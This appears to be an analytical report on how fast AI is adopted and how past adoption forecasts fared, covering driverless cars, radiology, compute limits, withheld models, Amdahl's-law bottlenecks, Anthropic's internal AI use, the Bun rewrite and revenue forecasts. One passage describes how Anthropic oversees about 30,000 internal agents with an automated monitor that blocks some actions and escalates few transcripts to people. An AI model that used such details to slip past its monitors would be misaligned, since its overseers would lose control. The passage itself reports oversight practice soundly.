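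The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so driving itself doesn't require decades of data. If future AI learns from less experience, testing could be much shorter. Current services don't show whether that will happen, but they do show that later cities can take less time than the first. Waymo opened in three metropolitan areas on one day, after tens of thousands of people there had signed up for access. A product that takes a long time to become dependable can therefore still spread fairly quickly afterward.

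Regulatory approval is no longer the only limit on Waymo in California. In August the regulator approved service across 18 counties, and the area in Waymo's filings more than tripled, but rides in the third quarter were 3% lower than in the second. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been preparing to expand, or the freeway pause may have left cars in the wrong places.

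The cars also still need human help. Waymo's remote staff helped them about 4 times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters. Collisions, including even the lightest contact, did fall, to 6.0 per million miles. Narayanan considers driverless cars already much safer than human drivers, yet some politicians want to ban them. Proof of safety may therefore be necessary for adoption but not sufficient.

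### Reading medical scans

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would outperform them within five years.

The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, according to Prospect. Yet it employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction, which he has withdrawn. That is an increase of about 5% a year over about nine years.

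Mayo is only one hospital group, so it cannot represent the profession, and it may have hired more radiologists just because it grew. Still, Narayanan cites projections in his slides that employment in radiology will grow for decades. He doubts this is because radiologists are better than AI at some skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the report. Even if AI saves time on each scan, a hospital may order more scans. If the time a radiologist needs per scan falls by 30% and the number of scans grows by 43%, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

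Hinton's forecast combined a claim about what AI could do with a claim about how many radiologists hospitals would need. The second would not have followed even if the first had been right. Mayo's 250 models show that a careful institution can adopt many AI tools within a decade, but these are the narrow tools Goldfarb describes, which fit into the existing job instead of replacing it. A forecaster would see rapid change if they measured adoption by the number of tools, but no change if they measured it by the number of radiologists.

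### Chips, memory and power

Short supply delayed the adoption of some older technologies, as when southern farmers waited for suitable hybrid seed. It mattered less for software, because another copy costs almost nothing and runs on the buyer's own computer. But most AI runs in data centres, and the supplier has to provide the chips, memory and electricity for every answer. An agent that works for hours uses far more of these than a short chat does, so supply limits how heavily people use AI more than how many people use it.

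Demand for AI can quickly outgrow supply. The output of ChatGPT Enterprise grew about sevenfold in nine months, or about thirteenfold a year. If demand for all AI grew that fast while suppliers doubled their number of chips and tripled the output of each, supply would grow sixfold in a year. Demand that started equal to supply would then be more than twice as large. Suppliers would have to raise prices, limit use or offer weaker models, which could end the cheap access that made AI easy to try.

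The scarcest of chips, memory and power limits how much AI a company can run, so more chips will not help a company that is short of memory or power. Power is often the slowest to expand, because a new plant or grid connection can take years. More efficient chips and models ease all three shortages, because they produce more answers from the same equipment.

In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its grid. How much such a pause slows AI depends on its length and on whether developers can build elsewhere. Suppose national data-centre capacity would have doubled in a year, with a fifth of the new capacity in Texas. If none of that fifth moved to another state, a one-year pause would leave national capacity 10% lower than planned, which is a delay of less than two months if capacity doubles every year. People in Texas could still use AI from data centres elsewhere.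 Similar pauses in many states would have a much larger effect, and developers could not avoid them by moving.

### Models that developers hold back

In 2026 AI developers sometimes chose not to sell the best product they could make, whereas makers of tractors and computers generally did. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

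Restricting advanced hacking functions limits how far one kind of use can spread but hardly affects the rest, because few office workers need those functions. Withholding a whole model delays everything that only the new model can do, but firms can keep finding uses for the models they already have. Where redesigning work is the main obstacle, a pause in new releases might barely slow adoption.

When one company holds back a model over safety concerns, the delay for customers may be short. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. If a rival releases a similar model four months later, customers lose about four months. But if every developer meets the same safety problem, rivals may hold back too, and the delay could be longer.

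Governments could lengthen such delays. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that enforcing limits on dangerous capabilities would eventually require licences for new models and restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They oppose this, partly because it would cut off useful access for many people to stop a few. They would rather invest in defences such as better security for hospitals and power grids.

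Such restrictions could also mean that improvements to AI slow its adoption, unlike improvements to older technologies. Better tractors gave farmers more reason to buy, and nobody withheld them for being too powerful. An improvement that makes an AI model more useful to customers can also give its developer or a government a reason to withhold it.

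## Could AI systems speed up their own adoption?

The strongest argument against using past adoption rates to forecast AI deployment is that AI systems may speed up their own adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, propose a new way to organise the work and answer its users' questions. No earlier technology could do much of the work needed for its own adoption. People had to redesign factory floors for electric motors and teach farmers to drive tractors. If AI systems shorten the slow parts of adoption, past rates no longer apply.

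*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the argument that AI systems could speed up their own adoption and the replies to it. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked it.) Supporters expect highly capable systems to adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Their case depends on several steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

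| Step | Observed or assumed? |
|---|---|
| AI can do much of the technical work of deployment | Observed, mainly in software |
| Technical work takes up much of the time that adoption needs | Assumed; it differs widely between products |
| AI can also redesign workflows and train staff | Observed in part, mainly at AI companies |
| Organisations decide faster, or let AI decide for them | Mostly assumed |
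| Wider use leads to better AI, which speeds up adoption again | AI already helps to build new AI; the effect on other firms' adoption is assumed |

Without the last step, AI would speed up adoption only once, as a good installer would. With it, adoption would keep accelerating.

### Citrini Research and Citadel Securities

Two financial firms argued about such a loop in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2%. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, and the improved AI lets them lay off more. Laid-off workers spend less, which pushes other companies to cut costs in the same way. Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake".

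In the scenario, companies threatened by AI adopt it most aggressively because they can't risk holding out. Developers in the scenario also use coding agents to build competitors in weeks, including dozens of food-delivery apps that pass almost the whole fee to the driver.

Citrini also explains why a recession would not stop the spending. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

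Budget cycles still cause some delay. Firms set their 2026 budgets in late 2025, so their buyers could not account for the new coding agents until the mid-year review.

Citadel Securities (2026) replied within days that a technology that improves itself does not necessarily spread faster ("recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption"). Citadel expects adoption to follow an S-curve and level off, because reorganising a company is expensive, regulators step in and later uses are less profitable. It also expects computing costs to limit how many workers AI can replace. Rapid automation would raise demand for computing and therefore its price, and firms would keep employing people wherever that was cheaper.

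The S-curve argument is weak because a curve that levels off can still be very steep and have a very high ceiling. The cost argument is better, but the limit it describes would affect some tasks long before others. If a task costs $40 in wages and $4 in computing, the price of computing must rise tenfold before the worker becomes cheaper. If the computing costs $30, a rise of a third is enough. More efficient chips and models would also keep raising the limit.

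Citadel's best evidence was a survey in which the share of Americans who used AI daily for work stayed fairly stable. Citadel also cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over a year. That rise is evidence against mass layoffs, but it doesn't show that adoption is slow, because a firm may hire more engineers when AI makes each of them more productive.

Both firms take part in the markets they write about. Citrini publishes research for investors, and Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell securities (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reports that Citrini's essay may have contributed to that week's market fall. Neither firm's confidence is strong evidence, so the argument has to be judged on its reasoning.

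### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose an industry would take ten years to adopt AI, with six years of technical work and four of human decisions, such as setting budgets, approving changes and negotiating with staff. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, six years become 0.6 and the total falls to 4.6. However fast AI becomes, the total can't fall below four. In general,

T = H + M / s,

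where T is the total time, H is the time for human decisions, M is the time the technical work used to take, and s is how many times faster AI does it. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to organisations and to society as a whole, although Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects very rapid progress in AI itself.

The table gives the total in years for different assumptions.

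| Speed of technical work | Human decisions take 4 years | Human decisions take 2 years | Human decisions take 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 times as fast | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 times as fast | 4.06 | 2.06 | 1.06 |

Once AI does the technical work ten times faster, human decisions make up 87% of the remaining time. Another tenfold speedup would save about half a year, while halving the decision time would save two years.

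If the ten years cover the rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, shortening them to 4.6 years raises the S-curve's growth rate, r, from 0.44 to about 0.95. Hybrid corn made the same rise in four years in some regions, so a very large gain in technical speed could still leave adoption within the historical range.

If decisions and technical work run side by side, adoption takes six years to begin with, and AI can shorten it only to four.

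The time people need for their part of the work could also grow. Anthropic's staff began merging so much more code that review became a new bottleneck, and the company has more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. If AI doubled the number of proposals that managers had to judge, and each took as long to judge as before, the four years of decisions would become eight. The total would then be 8.6 years, not much less than the original ten.

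### AI companies as their own customers

AI developers have probably adopted AI faster and more deeply than anyone else. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier, higher claim by Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure includes only lines merged into production.

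Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that rise requires a speed of at least r = 7 a year, compared with about 0.40 for American adults since 2024. The comparison favors Anthropic, though, because more than 90% of its research was already at or above the next level down, at which Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. When so many tasks are just below a threshold, a modest improvement can move many of them past it.

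Anthropic also relied on Claude to produce the figures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the ratings.

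Even at Anthropic, the gain shrinks the closer one gets to the final result:

- **Code.** In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- **Output, as staff see it.** In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
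- **Research progress.** In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the size of the bottleneck. If AI made coding eight times faster and changed nothing else, but work as a whole became less than twice as fast, then other tasks must have taken more than about 43% of the time before the speedup. If coding became only four times faster, the same overall result would mean they had taken more than a third. These tasks include choosing what to work on, judging results, and waiting for experiments to run.

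The staff estimates deserve the least weight. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's own 2025 experiment, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at estimating how much time the tools save them.

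### The rewrite of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year, and would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features in the meantime.

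The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives times for some stages of the rewrite. Working in parallel, copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in about two days, with two AI reviews of each change. None of the code compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Most of the remaining time was spent on testing and repairs.

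If a year of work really fell to 11 days, the technical part became about 33 times faster. But Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used an unreleased model, so an ordinary firm could not have done the same at that time. The year is also his own estimate, since nobody did the project by hand.

The conditions were also unusually good. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked in any programming language, so Claude could immediately check whether the new code behaved like the old code. Few hospitals or law firms have a comparable way to check their work. One person could also decide whether to accept the result. Still, according to the account quoted in Willison (2026), Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the process, reading the output and correcting Claude's instructions.

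The new version reached different users at different times. Anthropic built it into its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June. On 19 July, 32 days later, Willison (2026) found that the latest regular release of Bun itself still dated from May, although a test version in Rust was available. If the wait for a regular release had been 32 days either way, the total time would have fallen from 397 days to 43, which is about nine times faster instead of 33. The wait would have been a small part of the 397 days but about three quarters of the 43.

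### From more code to more adoption

Programmers outside AI companies also use coding agents heavily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. GitHub recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate.

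These figures track activity rather than finished software. A change may be an experiment, a correction of an earlier change or part of a project that nobody uses, so they don't measure how much of the extra work reaches users.

Even when AI writes useful code, releases may increase much less than coding speed. Suppose a company takes 12 weeks over each release, six for coding and six for design, testing and approval. If AI makes coding three times as fast, each release takes eight weeks, so the company publishes only 50% more releases.

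Demand sets another limit, which Amdahl's law leaves out. People adopt a new release only if they want it and have time to try it. If AI lets a thousand developers each publish another app, people may still spend the same number of hours on apps. Easier production would then speed up adoption only where a lack of suitable software was holding users back.

One claim is that AI will speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to each firm's systems. This software usually has a customer waiting for it, unlike another app in a crowded store, so more of the extra code AI produces might reach users. But it has to work with old records and security rules that the AI agent may not be able to see. The number of code changes is therefore a poor measure of how quickly firms are adopting AI.

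### Evidence from other office work

Outside software, the evidence is older and more mixed. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used the language model GPT-4. The consultants completed more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but performed substantially worse on tasks beyond those abilities.

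A firm therefore has to find out which of its tasks AI does well before relying on AI for them. Better models can do more of the tasks, but somebody has to check again with each new model. This checking counts as human work unless the firm trusts AI to do it.

Sarma and colleagues also cite research on the Danish labour market, which found that AI had very little effect up to early 2024. This shows that chatbots alone had not removed the obstacles to adoption by then. It can't show whether agents remove the obstacles to their own adoption, because firms did not yet have today's agents.

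### Can human decisions take less time?

The calculation assumes that human decisions take a fixed four years. Pressure from competitors could shorten that time, new firms could avoid some of the decisions, and organisations could hand others over to AI.

In Citrini's scenario, competition speeds up adoption. A board that would normally debate a reorganisation for two years may approve it in a month if a rival has halved its prices. But factory owners in 1900 also had competitors, so past adoption rates already reflect the usual competitive pressure. Competition would make AI spread faster than past technologies only if the pressure is stronger now than it was then. Cheap coding agents are a reason to expect stronger pressure in software, where a customer can threaten to build a replacement, but they do little to intensify competition between hospitals.

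A new firm has no old workflow to redesign or staff to retrain, so its delay is the time it needs to win customers. Suppose AI-based firms have 1% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles each year. They would take about 6.6 years to reach half the market, longer than the 4.6 years the established firms in the earlier example would take to adopt AI. If the ratio quadrupled each year, they would need only about 3.3 years, and how fast established firms change would no longer be the main constraint. Growth that fast is plausible for an app, but much less so for a bank, which needs a licence and its customers' trust.

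Delegating work to AI systems would speed up adoption most, because machines would do tasks that now take people's time. Anthropic has begun to do this with code review, a bottleneck at the company. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to its code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. That helps human reviewers, but the bugs it would have missed are a reason to keep them.

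Anthropic has gone further and automated most of the supervision of its agents. About 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. People could not have read even the flagged transcripts at that rate, so the company could not have run this many agents without automating most of the checking.

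Other organisations can copy the method only where they can accept the consequences of a missed error. A software company can often reverse a bad change within minutes. A court can't delegate a judgment in the same way, and a hospital that let AI approve treatments would still be liable for them. Delegation is therefore likely to spread first to decisions that are easy to reverse. This would shorten adoption by years in some industries and barely change it in others.

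Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can settle the dispute. Fast early uptake suggests that the obstacles are lower than they used to be, but small economic effects are consistent with both slow integration and a productivity J-curve. They think it may be necessary to observe how systems much more capable than today's perform in real organisations. Until then, it would be more useful to measure how long a firm takes to go from deciding to use AI for a task to relying on the result than to measure how much code AI writes. The time spent on technical work and on approvals would be recorded separately.

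Some delays would remain even if organisations delegated every decision to AI. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. It expects such bottlenecks to determine how fast change feels to most people.

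## How have forecasts of AI adoption fared?

Forecasts based on earlier technologies and companies greatly underestimated how many people would use AI and how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. An expert forecast of the share of work hours in which people use AI has been close so far. AI companies' forecasts for themselves have been both too high and too low, and it is too early to judge forecasts of productivity. The few forecasts below were chosen because they are well documented, so they are better evidence of the direction of errors than of how often forecasters are wrong.

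### Capability and deployment

In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, used the history of earlier technologies to draw up scenarios for automation. The World Economic Forum's *Nearly half of current jobs could be automated by 2055* (2017) reports their main result, that machines could do nearly half of all work by 2055, though politics and public opinion might delay this by up to 20 years. This was a forecast of deployment, because politics and public opinion affect whether people use a technology rather than whether it works.

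Eight years later, McKinsey estimated that existing AI and robots could automate 57% of American work hours if companies redesigned their work around them, as Ozimek (2025) reports in *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*. This is an estimate of what machines could do, whereas the 2017 forecast concerned what employers would actually have them do, so it doesn't show that the forecast came true three decades early. American workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their hours in spring 2026, and that figure counts hours in which AI helped, not hours of work that it took over.

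It is also too early to test the 2017 forecast. If automation follows a logistic curve that reaches half of all work in 2055, has a ceiling of 100% and takes 30 years to climb from 10% to 90%, machines would have taken over 1.4% of work by 2026. If the whole curve came 20 years later, the figure would be 0.1%. Current surveys of AI use could not distinguish between the two.

Forecasts for nearer dates can be just as hard to score if they don't specify a measure of adoption. Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare two surveys in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. In a McKinsey survey that includes many large corporations, 88% of firms used AI in November 2025, while the Census Bureau's figure for March 2026 was about 17%. A 2023 forecast that at least half of all firms would use AI by 2026 would have been right by the first survey and far too high by the second.

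### Users

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, tested whether past adoption rates would have predicted the spread of ChatGPT. It used figures on how quickly American households took up technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. The time a technology needed to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Epoch AI extended these trends to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

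| Share of Americans | Time predicted by the household trend | Time observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 years | Just under 2 years, for weekly use of ChatGPT |
| 30% | About 10.5 years | About 2.5 years, for weekly use of ChatGPT |
| 50% | About 12 years | Under 3 years, for any use of generative AI at ages 18 to 64 |

Adoption was about four times faster than the trend implied, even though the trend already allowed for newer technologies spreading faster. One likely reason is that ChatGPT was free to try. The comparison is also uneven, because the old figures count households that own a device and the new ones count people who use a service.

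The choice of past cases may have made the trend slower. Epoch AI included only technologies that had reached 70% of households in data ending in 2005, which excluded the internet, probably the closest comparison. Epoch AI acknowledges this selection but doesn't think it changes the result much. The test was also done with hindsight, so it shows how the method would have performed but not how a forecaster in 2022 would have used it.

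A more cautious comparison has held up better. In 2024, when fewer than 5% of American firms used AI, VoxEU's *Should AI stay or should AI go* compared that figure with the adoption paths of computers and electricity, and concluded that AI had a long way to go before economists could detect its effect on the whole economy. By October 2025 the share had reached about 10% on the Census Bureau's original question. Adoption had grown rapidly, but about nine in ten firms were still not counted as users. A forecast could therefore be right that AI had far to spread without indicating much about how fast it would spread.

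Epoch AI also made a forecast from past data on AI adoption. Its adjusted version of Ramp's payments data showed nearly 40% of American businesses paying for AI in 2025, and a simple S-curve fitted to the data reached about 80% by 2028. A logistic curve between those points, with a ceiling of 100%, gives roughly 55 to 62% for September 2026, depending on the exact dates. Ramp's own index was above 50% by then. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI weighted the data by industry to make them more representative, but the forecast has not clearly failed.

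### Hours of work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and government policy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030.

This forecast is easier to score than most because the institute said in advance how it would measure the result. According to a prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, the answer will come from a future edition of the St. Louis Fed's study or from a similar one that an expert panel chooses. The page also gives medians of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

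A straight line between those two medians gives 6% for 2026, and the measured share that spring was 6.3%. The 2025 median was probably a little low, since the share had already reached 4.1% in late 2024 and kept rising.

To reach 18% by mid-2030, the share would have to grow by about 30% a year. It grew by about 33% a year between late 2024 and spring 2026. If it instead keeps adding about 1.5 percentage points a year, it will reach only 12%. The 2030 median is therefore plausible, but it depends on the share continuing to grow at a similar percentage rate as it gets larger.

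A median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. On the prediction-market page, where people bet small amounts of play money, the odds implied a 15% chance that the 2030 share would be below 10%. They implied a 20% chance of "other", meaning anything outside the listed ranges, which stopped at 50%.

The same experts seem to have been too cautious about investment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expected yearly private investment in AI worldwide to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030. Anthropic alone had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. A company's cash is not a year's investment, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that forecasters who are right about how much workers use AI can still be wrong about how much money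 goes into it.

### Revenue and the record of fast-growing companies

In 2025 OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $13 billion that year to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compared this projected growth with that of American companies over the past fifty years, leaving out growth that came mainly from mergers.

| Growth in yearly revenue | Cases that Epoch AI found |
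|---|---|
| From under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years | Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google |
| From about $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years | Tesla and Meta (7 years); Nvidia, Apple and Amazon (8); Walmart (9); Google (10) |
| More than doubling in one year from above $10 billion | Nvidia (twice), Gilead Sciences and Cheniere Energy |

OpenAI's revenue growth up to 2025 was rare but not unprecedented, while the growth it projected for the next three years was faster than that of any company on the list. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five years to grow its revenue from $10 billion to $100 billion. Based on past companies' growth, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI would "probably not" meet its projection.

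The list has two weaknesses as a base rate. Epoch AI found the companies largely by asking AI chatbots and then checking some of the answers, so it may have missed cases. The list also doesn't count the companies that reached $10 billion but not $100 billion, and without that number, the seven that reached both can't be turned into a probability.

Later figures exceeded much of this historical range. AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year.

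| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | About $1 billion | Annualized revenue |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | About $9 billion | Company statements |
| May 2026 | No figure | Over $47 billion | Company statement |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Close to $50 billion at its end | $68 billion on average | OpenAI's finance chief; Anthropic's quarterly revenue multiplied by four |

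These figures are not directly comparable with the yearly revenues in Epoch AI's list. If a company's annualized revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion over a year, its revenue for that year is only about $3.6 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, about half of its annualized figure at the end of December. The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently: OpenAI records only its own share of the customer's payment, while Anthropic records all of it (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

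Even measured by yearly revenue, Anthropic has grown faster than any company on Epoch AI's list except perhaps Moderna, which sold a vaccine in a pandemic. Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and the earlier filing. Google and Facebook each earned less than $1 billion in their sixth financial year, according to Blick's *Anthropic prépare son entrée en bourse avec 132 milliards*. Anthropic would pass $50 billion in its sixth year even if its fourth-quarter revenue were no higher than its third-quarter revenue.

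OpenAI also seems to be ahead of its projection for 2026, which implied revenue of about $30 billion. A person familiar with the figures told Bloomberg that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. If fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion, the last three quarters will total about $29 billion, before counting the first. It is too early to check the forecast of $100 billion for 2028.

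Extending AI companies' own growth worked better than comparing them with older firms. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* put the company on course to exceed $20 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, which it did. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* then suggested that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 if growth continued at 10 times a year, though it called such extrapolation aggressive. Growth at that rate would have taken Anthropic from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $23 billion by the end of May, but the company reported twice that amount.

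Much of the increase came from customers who already used Anthropic's products. Its amended filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over the preceding 12 months was about 13 times as high. If the retention figure covers all customers, those already paying a year earlier account for roughly two thirds of the revenue. A forecast based on the number of adopters would have missed most of this growth.

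You and Bye offer two explanations for the surge. Coding agents may have passed a threshold of usefulness around the end of 2025 and caused a single spurt, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Or each new level of capability may start its own S-curve, in which case revenue could keep growing quickly for as long as AI improves. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but the calculation shows that growth must either slow within a few years or transform the economy.

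### Forecasts that were too fast

By the end of 2026, there were signs of slower growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, after rising by more than 140% between the first and second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but a third-quarter forecast based on the second quarter's growth rate would have been far too high.

OpenAI missed a revenue forecast made only months earlier. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. People familiar with the matter said this was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of just over $60 billion. They largely blamed the weak reception of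 a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures.

In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion beat the company's target, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. OpenAI had detailed customer data in both years, so a lack of data cannot easily explain the errors. A company's revenue over a few months depends heavily on how customers receive its latest model and on what rivals release, both of which are hard to predict from any adoption curve.

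A miss by one supplier is also weak evidence that customers are adopting AI more slowly, especially since OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026. If a company halves its price and customers use its product 80% more, its revenue still falls by 10%.

Press reports can make growth look faster than it is. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said that annualized revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of that month. The sources may have counted something different, such as signed contracts, but a forecast based on the unconfirmed figure would have started about 40% too high.

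Some forecasts of user growth were also too fast. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users later than OpenAI had planned, though the delay was small compared with the error in the household trend, which was off by years. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. The paying share has roughly doubled since April 2025, when 20 million of 500 million users paid.

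Managers may set a target they don't expect to reach in order to motivate staff or attract investors, so a missed target is not necessarily a failed forecast. The same caution applies to Ford's and Lyft's 2016 predictions about driverless cars, which were also commercial announcements.

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His remark was mainly about capability, but it matters for adoption forecasts that assumed agents would soon do a wider range of office work. If such a forecast fails, forecasters need to know whether agents could not do the work, which calls for a better forecast of AI progress, or whether firms were slow to give it to them, which calls for a better forecast of how organisations change.

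### Productivity

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used earlier technological revolutions to estimate that AI would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. At that rate, productivity in 2034 would be about 8 to 14% higher than without AI.

Two months earlier, in slides for a talk called *Economic Impacts of AI*, Aghion (2024) noted that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Netflix took two and a half years. This is compatible with his forecast with Bunel because the forecast concerns the gain from using AI, not how quickly people start using it.

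No measure of productivity yet allows a direct check of these forecasts, because nobody can observe how much the economy would have grown without AI. The nearest substitute is the time that workers think they save. Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate of that time, as a share of all work hours, rose by 0.6 percentage points in the year to early 2026. If workers used all the extra time to produce more, it would have added about 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth that year, a little below Aghion and Bunel's range. If they spent some of it on other things, the gain would have been smaller.

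Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also had lower expectations. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. But Aghion and Bunel forecast an average for the whole decade, so if AI follows a productivity J-curve, slow growth in the first few years would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

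## How can a forecast allow for a change of conditions?

A forecaster can allow for a change of conditions by projecting several curves instead of one and giving each a probability. It helps to do the work in this order:

1. Define the target exactly, including who measures it and how.
2. Choose past cases in which the same factor limited adoption.
3. List the conditions that differ now or could change before the forecast date.
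4. If important conditions differ, shorten the horizon or widen the range.
5. Name in advance the observations that would show a break.

The example below applies these checks to the share of American firms using AI, two and five years ahead.

### The target

The target is the share of firms with employees that tell the Census Bureau they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Other definitions give very different adoption rates. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 66% of small businesses used AI.

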